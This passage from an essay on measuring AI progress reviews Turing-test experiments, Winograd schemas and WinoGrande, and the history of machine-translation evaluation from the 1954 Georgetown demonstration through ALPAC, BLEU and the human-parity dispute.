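Jones and Bergen ran a third study to test whether the models had passed only because five minutes was too short. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, all of which ran for the full fifteen minutes, with nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, and both passed.

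GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but it took a longer test, which may explain the difference. Llama and ELIZA played under both time limits, and among Prolific participants Llama fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, but together they suggest that the longer test was about ten points harder for every system. Without these two comparisons, nobody could have separated the effect of the different model from the effect of the longer test. The third study had no plain-prompt games, so it doesn't show whether extra time reduces the benefit of a persona.

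Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. They also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, as a benchmark for how often interrogators err when no machine is present. In 37 games with a machine, only one interrogator mistook GPT-4 Turbo for the human. They conclude that claims that language models have passed the test are unsupported.

That conclusion is broader than their experiment supports. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old when they revised the paper in August 2026 and is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Jones and Bergen note that interrogators in earlier three-player tests caught older models more than 90% of the time. The two teams therefore disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators were also not experts, so the test had strict rules on time and procedure but not on who asked the questions.

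One success in 37 also shows why scores near zero are hard to compare. It is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 14%. A model that fools one interrogator in twenty would succeed at most once in about 44% of such experiments, and a model that fools one in a hundred would do so in about 95%. The experiment would often give both models the same result, even though the second is much worse.

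To see what strictness does to a single model, somebody has to run that model through an easy test and a hard one. Rahimov and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, both with and without a persona. In the easy test, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the stricter test, the participant had five minutes with a person and the model side by side. The human witness now helped the interrogator to identify the model, and both earned a bonus if they succeeded. A short quiz screened out people who had not read the instructions. The number of participants whom the model fooled was:

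| Test | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 of 41 (32%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Stricter | 2 of 29 (7%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |

The persona added 24 points in the easy test and 22 in the stricter one, so the two columns are almost as far apart in the lower row as in the upper one. If strict conditions removed the trick, this gap should have closed. Without the persona, the model lost most of its points under the stricter conditions, so the persona multiplied its score by about four there, compared with less than two in the easy test. The groups are small, and each gain could be some 20 points larger or smaller, so the similarity may be luck. Rahimov and colleagues also changed many conditions at once, so the effects of the time, the comparison with a person and the money can't be separated. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that moderate strictness removes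 tricks first and real ability only later, because the plain model scored close to the floor while the persona still helped.

Rahimov and colleagues also use their test to criticise Jones and Bergen's. In Jones and Bergen's test, participants took turns as interrogator and witness, received no bonus for a right answer, and exchanged about eight messages per conversation, compared with fourteen in the stricter test. They identified ELIZA only about three times in four, which Rahimov and colleagues see as a sign of a problematic set-up. The criticism has some merit, since a 1960s program should not pass as human under serious questioning. But ELIZA scored only 17% in the fifteen-minute study, and GPT-5 still scored 59% with similar participants, so inattention explains only part of the models' success.

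A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), separates live questioning from reading. It reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, covering three language tasks (conversation, word association and describing images) and three visual ones (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look). Most judges saw a single response or a finished conversation and could not ask questions, like the psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts. These judges labelled the AI conversations as AI only 47% of the time.

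In a smaller live test, judges themselves questioned a person and a model. They identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time, but they did not always identify Llama 3 70B, whose safeguards the researchers had disabled. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored zero, as any weaker program presumably would have, so the live test could not measure any of the progress that led up to that model.

Zhang and colleagues also used machines as judges. Most were simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples, while the human judges had no training in most of the tests. The classifiers distinguished AI from human responses better than people did. When one classifier was trained on only as many examples as human judges had seen in an experiment that gave them feedback, people did better than it on colour estimation, but it still did better on two other visual tasks. Whether a program passes can therefore depend on the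 judge, so a report of a pass should always say who judged. The study also found almost no correlation between how well systems imitated people and how they did on conventional measures of AI performance, which is another reason not to treat a win rate as a measure of general ability.

### Expert judges and a 24-hour test

In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version of the Turing test in which the judge is a leading specialist. An astrophysicist, for example, questions a machine and an eminent colleague about astrophysics without knowing which is which. The judge may set problems and ask for explanations or theories. The machine succeeds if the judge cannot reliably pick out the human. Feigenbaum wanted to test the quality of a machine's reasoning without also testing everyday conversation and common sense.

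Feigenbaum also narrowed the subject, but he did so to allow deeper probing, whereas the Loebner committee's topic rule came with a ban on probing. A program could not excuse its ignorance by posing as a teenager in this test, because it would have to pass as an eminent expert in a field such as astrophysics. Expert questioning can therefore rule out a trick that still worked in longer conversations and against paid interrogators. However, no conversational program of 2003 would have lasted long in this test, and for years afterwards better programs would have failed just as completely.

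Even with an expert judge, a machine could fail Feigenbaum's test by being too good. Bergen told UC San Diego that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. A specialist might recognise the machine because it answers better than any colleague would, or because it knows the neighbouring fields equally well. Asking the judge whose answers were better would avoid this problem, but it would turn the imitation game into a contest of expertise.

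The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor chose length instead. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that it would not. Under the rules, which they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer. The computer has to meet two conditions:

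- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

A committee of three chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose the third. The committee's main task is to prevent cheating. The judges need not be experts. All candidates may invent their life histories, and the rules rely on two hours of questions to expose a persona with no intelligence behind it.

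The bet's test is much more convincing as a final criterion than a five-minute chat, though three judges are very few. If one judge in four would take a program for human, and the judges decide independently, the program has a 16% chance of fooling at least two of the three. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. The bet would be almost useless for measuring progress, because the Long Now Foundation, which administers it, need not hold more than two sessions before the last one in 2029. The wager might therefore yield only three readings in 27 years.

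Jones and Bergen's results do not settle the bet, because their longest conversations lasted fifteen minutes, an eighth of the required time. To win, Kurzweil needs a machine to pass the test under the agreed rules, and as of December 2026 he had three years left for that to happen.

### Block's lookup table

Even a very strict test faces an objection that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. An interrogator can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose programmers write down every sensible one and store them in a machine. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers for an hour, whatever the interrogator asked. Yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster,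 because the programmers had done all the thinking when they wrote the conversations. If he is right, sensible conversation does not by itself make a machine intelligent, however strict the test.

The usual reply, which Shieber developed in later work, is that no such machine could exist, because its table would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A very conservative assumption is that an interrogator always has 1,000 sensible things to say next. A typical five-minute game in Jones and Bergen's first two studies had about four messages from the interrogator, so the table would need about 1,000⁴ replies, or 10¹². The fifteen-minute games had about eleven messages, which would require 10³³ replies. A two-hour interview at the same pace would have 88 messages and require 10²⁶⁴ replies, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that passes the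 two-hour test must therefore use a method that needs far less storage and works for conversations nobody wrote down in advance.

Block's logical point still holds, since his machine is conceivable. But a final criterion only has to provide good evidence, and a machine that cannot be built gives no reason to doubt the evidence from real machines. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, less than half the number of replies in the five-minute table, so even its short conversations do not come from a complete table of this kind.

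The argument from limited resources is weaker for short tests with predictable questions. A program that only has to handle the usual questions doesn't need the complete table, and most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk. ELIZA won between a sixth and a quarter of its games with stock replies. The argument rules out prepared answers only when the questioning is long and hard to predict, and weaker programs all score close to zero under those conditions.

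## Winograd schemas, a short test meant to require understanding

A good Turing test takes hours, and its result depends on who asks the questions. A single small task that no machine could do without general intelligence would be a much more convenient test.

Researchers call such a task AI-complete, meaning that a machine supposedly can't do it well without human-level general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s, and people have since applied it to computer vision, translation and understanding language. In his 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream, Erik Mueller added daydreaming to the list and wrote that solving any one of these problems would solve all the others.

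The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. NP is roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Theorists have proved this for many problems by constructing the translations. Nobody has done the same for AI. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of the class of AI problems, and they know of no procedure for translating a task such as making coffee into a question about pronouns. Calling a task AI-complete is therefore a conjecture that it has no shortcut, often based only on the fact that nobody has thought of one.

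Chess once had a similar reputation. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, writes that people often take skill at "intellectual" games as a sign of intelligence, so a strong chess program could count as progress toward an intelligent machine. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely through brute computing force, but it was useful only for chess. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that chess was never a very good test of intelligence, because most people play it badly without being any less intelligent. A better test would use something nearly everyone does without effort.

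### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a short test meant to require understanding, and *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) developed it. The three researchers had read transcripts of the Loebner Prize, in which programs used jokes and canned small talk to avoid answering questions. They wanted questions that a program couldn't evade, that any native speaker would find easy, and that needed no expert to mark. Their best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair. In his example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence or because "they" advocate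 it.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, here the suitcase, will be right about "small" and wrong about "big", so over a whole test it will do no better than chance. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes. A rule that looks only at that word also fails if the word goes equally well with both nouns, as "big" and "small" do with trophies and suitcases. To answer reliably, a program seems to need to know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

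This protection depends on word choice. Levesque and colleagues rejected a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that statistics about which words appear together in a large body of text would not reveal the answers.

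Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking "in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim that it was behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. Both claims are about a full pass. But they also listed incremental progress as a major advantage, because they could supply question sets ranging from a ten-year-old's level to a university student's. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2015) likewise presented the test as both an alternative to the Turing test and a way to measure progress in commonsense reasoning. So the test was meant from the start to be both a final criterion and a progress metric.

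Some colleagues doubted that the challenge would work even as a final criterion. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 that it would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Levesque and colleagues wrote that if statistical methods worked better than explicit knowledge, "so be it", but also that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. They gave no way to tell whether a winning system was of this kind.

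### From guessing to human level

The only contest took place in July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the prize was $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% and came within five points of human performance. Winograd schemas are hard to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so the contest began with a qualifying round of 60 ordinary pronoun problems, most of them from published texts. Four teams entered six systems. The best score was 58%, after a correction for unexpected punctuation in the input. Coin flips on 60 two-way questions would score that well about one time in eight, although a few of these questions had more than two options. Nobody qualified for the second round, so no contestant was tested on an actual Winograd schema. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most entrants had given their programs only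 the knowledge needed for the examples already published.

Language models soon did much better. In 2018 Trinh and Le put each candidate noun in place of the pronoun and let a language model calculate which of the two sentences was more probable. Other teams added fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Kocijan and colleagues list these results on the standard set of 273 sentences:

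| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Neural network built for pronoun problems | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on similar questions | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 88.3% |

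The BERT result was the work of Kocijan, then a graduate student, as Hovy had more or less predicted.

Human scores vary more than "easy for people" suggests. One study of 143 schemas from this set found 92.1%, another found 96.5%, and a third reported 86.5% without describing its method. Under the contest's rule, RoBERTa's 90.1% would be close enough to win if the human score were 92.1%, but not if it were 96.5%. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) describes how the organisers tried the contest's questions on 21 people. About 91% of the answers matched the intended ones, and the organisers then kept the questions on which people agreed most reliably.

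The small number of sentences also matters much more for tracking progress than for certifying success. Kocijan and colleagues defend small sets by pointing out that 100 sentences are ample to distinguish a system that is right half the time from people who are right 95% of the time. But small sets can't reliably measure smaller differences, such as the five sentences that separated GPT-2 and BERT. Trichelair and colleagues calculated in 2018 that if ten programs guessed at random on the standard set, the best of them would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. A researcher in 2017 who took a score of 55% as the start of progress could easily have been misled by luck.

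The test was therefore useful for measuring progress only briefly. Scores stayed near the floor until 2018 and were close to the ceiling by the end of 2019.

### The search for leaked cues

Perhaps the sentences were not as Google-proof as their writers thought. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so the word "repaired" is enough to show that "it" is the roof.

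These 37 sentences explain very little of the rise. A program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. RoBERTa answered 246 sentences correctly, so even if it got all 37 right, it also got at least 209 of the other 236, or 89%. If cues did explain its success, people hadn't noticed them.

Trichelair and colleagues proposed another check, which is to swap the two names in a schema. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) gives the example of Bob, who collapses on the sidewalk and sees Carl coming to help. "He was very ill" refers to Bob. After the swap it should refer to Carl, and a model that still answers Bob was responding to something other than the story. Kocijan and colleagues note that swapping the names did not hurt the 2018 rule-based system but did hurt some of the neural ones.

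Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to remove hidden cues automatically. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions in the style of Winograd schemas, and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear and not solvable by word association. Then they filtered these with an algorithm called AfLite:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
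2. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these lists, and had each one predict the answers to the questions it had not seen.
3. They removed up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers had answered correctly most often, counting only those with a success rate of at least 75%.
4. They repeated this until a round removed fewer than 500.

AfLite kept about 12,000 questions. It removed a pair about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting (in one version) or dull (in the other). "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, while "ignored" and "dull" are both negative, so a program can answer by matching the tone. But a person would also say that the monkey loved the balls because they were exciting. AfLite removes questions that are easy for a certain kind of model, and it can't detect whether they are easy because of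 a leaked cue or because the model has learned something true about monkeys and toys.

On the surviving questions, people scored 94% and RoBERTa 79%. Models given only the words around the gap scored between 50% and 52%, so the most obvious word associations were gone. But RoBERTa did no better than chance when Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, while training it on about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered collection raised its score on the same filtered test to 75%. Either the rejected questions are easier to learn from, or the filter left in subtler cues that a model can learn from the rejected questions.

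By 2021, a fine-tuned model called UNICORN had already scored 91% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues also found many poor questions in the filtered set, including one that mentions "square tablecloths" and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin, and so lacked the protection that pairing gave Levesque's original questions. Researchers also used WinoGrande to train models for the original test, and fine-tuning on it raised RoBERTa's score there to 90.1%.

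### Trick or progress?

The challenge was meant to be easy for people, easy to mark, and an adequate test of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of its developers, judged that it met the first two aims and failed the third. They say the mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to do the same.

There was evidence that the models of the time lacked some of the understanding the schemas were meant to require. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice. Another test, WNLI, presented schemas as true-or-false questions, such as whether "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from the sentence about the permit. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. When researchers converted the questions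 back into pronoun problems, scores rose to 75% and then 89%. The format should matter little to someone who understands the sentence about the permit.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, leftover cues, and knowledge leaked from the training text. When they corrected for these, scores fell sharply. The third is an odd criticism, because people also get much of their knowledge from reading. Kocijan and colleagues add that Elazar's team mainly studied systems fine-tuned for the task. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, so its score is harder to attribute to these flaws.

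The case for real progress rests on general models like GPT-2 and GPT-3. They learned to predict text, not to resolve pronouns, and their scores on schemas rose along with their other abilities. More capable general models also scored higher on WinoGrande. GPT-3 scored 77.7% and, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5%, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 69.2% in its smallest version and 80.2% in its largest. Sakaguchi and colleagues also found that training RoBERTa on WinoGrande first raised its score on a different test, COPA, which covers the causes and effects of everyday events, from 86.4% to 90.6%.

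Kocijan and colleagues wrote that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward reliable common sense, but it turned out to be. Training larger models on more text raised scores from 71% with GPT-2 to 88% with GPT-3, and also led to GPT-4 and GPT-5, which can do far more than resolve pronouns. Hofstadter was right that a system could pass without understanding language as people do, but wrong, at least about GPT-3, that the winning systems would be clever devices for this one problem.

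### Narrow programs against general ones

This history also bears on tricky cognitive synergy, Goertzel and Wigmore's conjecture that a simpler narrow program will beat a partly finished general system on any test. Winograd schemas are tiny stories with one question each, so under this conjecture the narrow programs should have won.

The narrow programs did badly. The 2016 entrants scored close to chance. The best later system on the full set that didn't use a pre-trained language model scored 62.4%, eight points below GPT-2, which was not trained for the task. The evidence here better supports ordinary cognitive synergy, the idea that components are of little use without one another. Sharma (2019) wrote a reasoning program that solved 84% of the schemas when a person analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. With an automatic parser analysing the sentences, it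 solved fewer than half.

A defender of the conjecture could point out that specialisation still raised scores. This is a better defence than calling language models narrow programs with broad uses, as with GPT-5, because that would allow any general system that wins to be reclassified as narrow. In 2020 a fine-tuned version of Google's T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 84.6% on WinoGrande, seven points above GPT-3, which had more than fifty times as many parameters. UNICORN's 91% in 2021 was also higher than GPT-4's score two years later, although GPT-4 was much more capable in general. The conjecture is wrong as a claim about every test, but these results support a weaker version, that at any given time a system prepared for the test can outscore a more general one that isn't. However, all of these specialised systems started from general language models, which is not what Goertzel and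 Wigmore had in mind.

So fine-tuned and general models don't belong on the same progress curve. A chart of the best WinoGrande score each year would show a decline from UNICORN to GPT-4.

### An invalid criterion and a misused one

The Winograd Schema Challenge and the Turing test both disappointed people, but for different reasons. A long, unrestricted Turing test is still a plausible final criterion, but people mistook lesser results for progress toward passing it. The Winograd challenge failed even as a test of full success, because RoBERTa scored about 90% without the common sense that such a score was supposed to show.

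The remedies also differ, because researchers can keep a valid criterion for certification and track progress on a separate scale, but they have to replace an invalid one. Kocijan and colleagues suggest free-form answers about long documents, or a questioner who probes the system's understanding, and accept that both would be harder to mark. WinoGrande cleaned up the questions but kept the old criterion, so even a perfectly clean set would have rested on the assumption that only common sense can resolve a pronoun.

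A test can be a usable measure of progress for a while even if it is an invalid test of full success. Whether or not a score of 90% proved understanding, Winograd schema scores between 2018 and 2020 ranked general language models in roughly the right order, as long as nobody had trained them for the test.

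## Machine translation, from perfect translation to automatic scores

Machine translation has the longest record of using a score that tracked progress without proving success. Researchers wanted to build a machine that could translate as well as a skilled person. For decades they failed, and in 2002 they adopted a crude count of matching words, which they used to guide their work for many years.

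### Sixty sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. The operator knew no Russian, but the machine printed sentences such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reports that the system used six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings to translate a little over 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry.

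Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents and some code numbers. The rules used the codes of neighbouring entries to choose an equivalent or to reverse the word order. For example, the computer translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" if the ending that followed was *-a* and as "coal" if it was *-ya*.

The English was good, which misled people. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side, forecast that machines might translate whole fields "five, perhaps three, years hence". Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules.

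Six rules had been enough for 60 sentences because the linguist Paul Garvin had fitted the rules and the dictionary to those sentences. None of the sentences was negative or a question, none had a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The demonstration therefore showed how good the English was only for sentences prepared in advance, but the forecasts depended on how many others the method could handle. Hutchins does not call the demonstration a fraud, since the chemistry rules would have worked for other sentences of the same patterns. But when Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

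### The box in the pen

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 as the first researcher in machine translation, and he later became the field's best-known critic. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote that early successes had created an illusion that a working system was "just around the corner". Researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

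Bar-Hillel offered a counterexample in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen. Readers know at once, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out a word's meaning by examining enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for readers who already know about the world, since John's story doesn't give the sizes of pens and boxes.

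Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine this knowledge. He thought that would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called utterly chimerical, partly because people can infer endlessly many facts from the ones they know. Somebody who knows that a room contains eight chairs, for example, also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. He admitted that sentences like his might be rare, but as long as some occurred, a publisher who wanted human-quality translation would need a person to check everything.

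Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success looked impressive. Suppose each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two English translations on average, which gives tens of thousands of combinations. A program that settles sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces these to 3⁴, or 81. It has eliminated more than 99% of the combinations, but the four remaining words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. He called this the "80% fallacy". He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain impossible.

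In effect, he held that translation was AI-complete. He was right that it takes knowledge of the world. The Winograd sentence about the trophy and the suitcase depends on the same kind of fact about sizes. But he was wrong to think no machine could have such knowledge. He assumed people would have to write it all down, whereas language models acquired much of it by learning to predict ordinary text.

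### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the US agencies funding this research appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC (1966) counted something as machine translation only if a computer produced useful text without human translation or editing. By that standard, it found "no machine translation of general scientific text" and no immediate prospect of any.

Every system failed this final criterion, but the committee also had a graded measure from a study in which people read Russian physics papers in different translations and answered questions. Readers of raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When an editor had corrected the output, the gaps were 3%, 11% and 13%. Repeating this test every few years could have shown whether machine translations were becoming more useful,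 though each round would have needed new readers.

ALPAC also made a much worse comparison. It printed recent output from four systems, of which one sample began "Biological experiments, conducted on various/different cosmic aircraft", and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. Taken as a trend, this would mean that ten years of research had made machine translation worse. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison a major flaw, because the newer systems were translating an ordinary article they had not been prepared for. ALPAC itself called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

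According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, although he adds that people can exaggerate its impact. Georgetown's project had already lost its funding in 1963, and the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". ALPAC's first recommendation was research on practical methods of evaluating translations.

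### How BLEU works

The most influential method came from IBM in 2002, when Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". It compares a machine's translation with one or more reference translations written by people. The calculation has four parts:

1. **Precision.** An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, BLEU takes the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference.
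2. **Clipping.** Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. Otherwise a program could print "the" ten times and get full marks for single words.
3. **Geometric mean.** BLEU multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root, so a translation with no matching four-word sequence scores zero.
4. **Brevity penalty.** A program could get high precision by printing only a few safe words. If its output has c words and the reference has r, and c is smaller than r, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). Longer output gets no penalty.

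The formula is BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions and BP is the brevity penalty. The score lies between 0 and 1, though researchers often multiply it by 100.

Take a sentence like those of 1954, with the reference "The quality of coal is determined by its calorie content". Three possible translations score as follows:

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
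|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quality of angle is determined by its calorie content | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.66 |
| The quality of coal is | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Its calorie content determines how good the coal is | 6/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0.89 | 0 |

Only the last translation is right, and it gets the lowest score. The first confuses coal with an angle, but only the n-grams containing the wrong word fail to match. Papineni and his colleagues didn't intend BLEU for single sentences. They added up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score, so that bad luck with one sentence would matter less. Extra references also allow more wordings of the same meaning to match. Even so, BLEU measures resemblance to the references rather than whether the meaning is right.

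### Why a crude score sped up research

Human evaluations could take months, and researchers had to pay for new judgements whenever a system changed. With BLEU, a team could collect reference translations once and then test a new idea every day, keeping the changes that helped. Most of these tests compared two versions of the same system on the same sentences. If the references had an unusual style, both versions' scores fell by about the same amount, so the difference could still show which version was better.

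The poor quality of the systems also helped. When a translation has scrambled word order and several untranslated Russian words, almost any real improvement produces more of the words and phrases that a human translator used. BLEU could therefore detect small gains long before any system met ALPAC's standard, so progress was no longer hidden.

Developers soon began tuning their systems automatically to raise BLEU, which made the score a target in the sense of Goodhart's law. It remained a useful measure at first, probably because the easiest way to match more of the references was still to translate better.

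In the original study, Papineni and his colleagues compared BLEU scores with human ratings of three programs and two human translators. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who read only the English. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the programs of 2002 were so much worse than the human translators that any sensible measure would have separated them, and that gap alone produces a high correlation.

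### Where BLEU stopped working

In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn described an early failure of BLEU. In a US government evaluation the year before, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped edit that entry's output, and their improvements did little to raise its BLEU score.

The problem became widespread as systems approached human quality. Two good translators often word a sentence differently, and BLEU counts the difference as a mistake. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft (2018), called comparison with references "nearly useless" for judging human or near-human translations. The researchers also found that some references were very poor, because the crowd workers who wrote them often used online translation programs or barely knew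 one of the languages.

Part of this decline is statistical and would happen even if nobody tried to game the score. Suppose differences in wording add random errors to BLEU with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true quality of the systems varies with a standard deviation of 10 points on the same scale, the correlation between score and quality is 10/√(10² + 2²), or 0.98. If the systems improve until their quality varies with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation falls to 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45, because the differences in quality are now smaller than the unchanged noise in the score.

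The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, checks for this every year by comparing automatic metrics with human ratings of the competing systems. Its 2019 report on metrics included the words "strong MT systems pose big challenges" in its title. In 2020 Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few unusually good or bad systems can give a metric a high overall correlation with human ratings even when it ranks the other systems poorly. The 2022 WMT report had "Stop using BLEU" in its title and recommended metrics based on neural networks.

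### The human-parity dispute

Hassan and colleagues used human ratings, not BLEU, to support their main claim that Microsoft's system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. They asked bilingual crowd workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately each translated sentence conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. They cautioned that parity did not mean error-free translation and might not hold for other subjects or languages.

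Like Jones and Bergen's criterion for passing the Turing test, this definition is easier to meet in a small study, and inattentive raters make it easier still.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same machine and human translations with professional translators. Some raters saw the Chinese and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Others saw only the two English versions and chose the better English. Both groups judged separate sentences and also whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Leaving out ties, their choices were:

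| Question and unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Raters showed no significant preference when judging the meaning of single sentences, the question closest to Microsoft's, which agrees with the original result. In the other three cases, the preference for the human translation was significant. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep an article consistent, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency. In one six-sentence article, the machine translated the name of an app as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", while the human translator used "WeChat Move the Car" throughout.

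The experiment was small, with four raters for each question before exclusions, and the raters often disagreed. Many still preferred the machine's version of a whole article. But using expert raters would not have reversed the finding on meaning by itself, since the same professionals found no significant difference when they judged single sentences. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues also found that part of the Chinese test material was itself a translation. When they counted only texts first written in Chinese, the evidence showed that the system had not reached parity.

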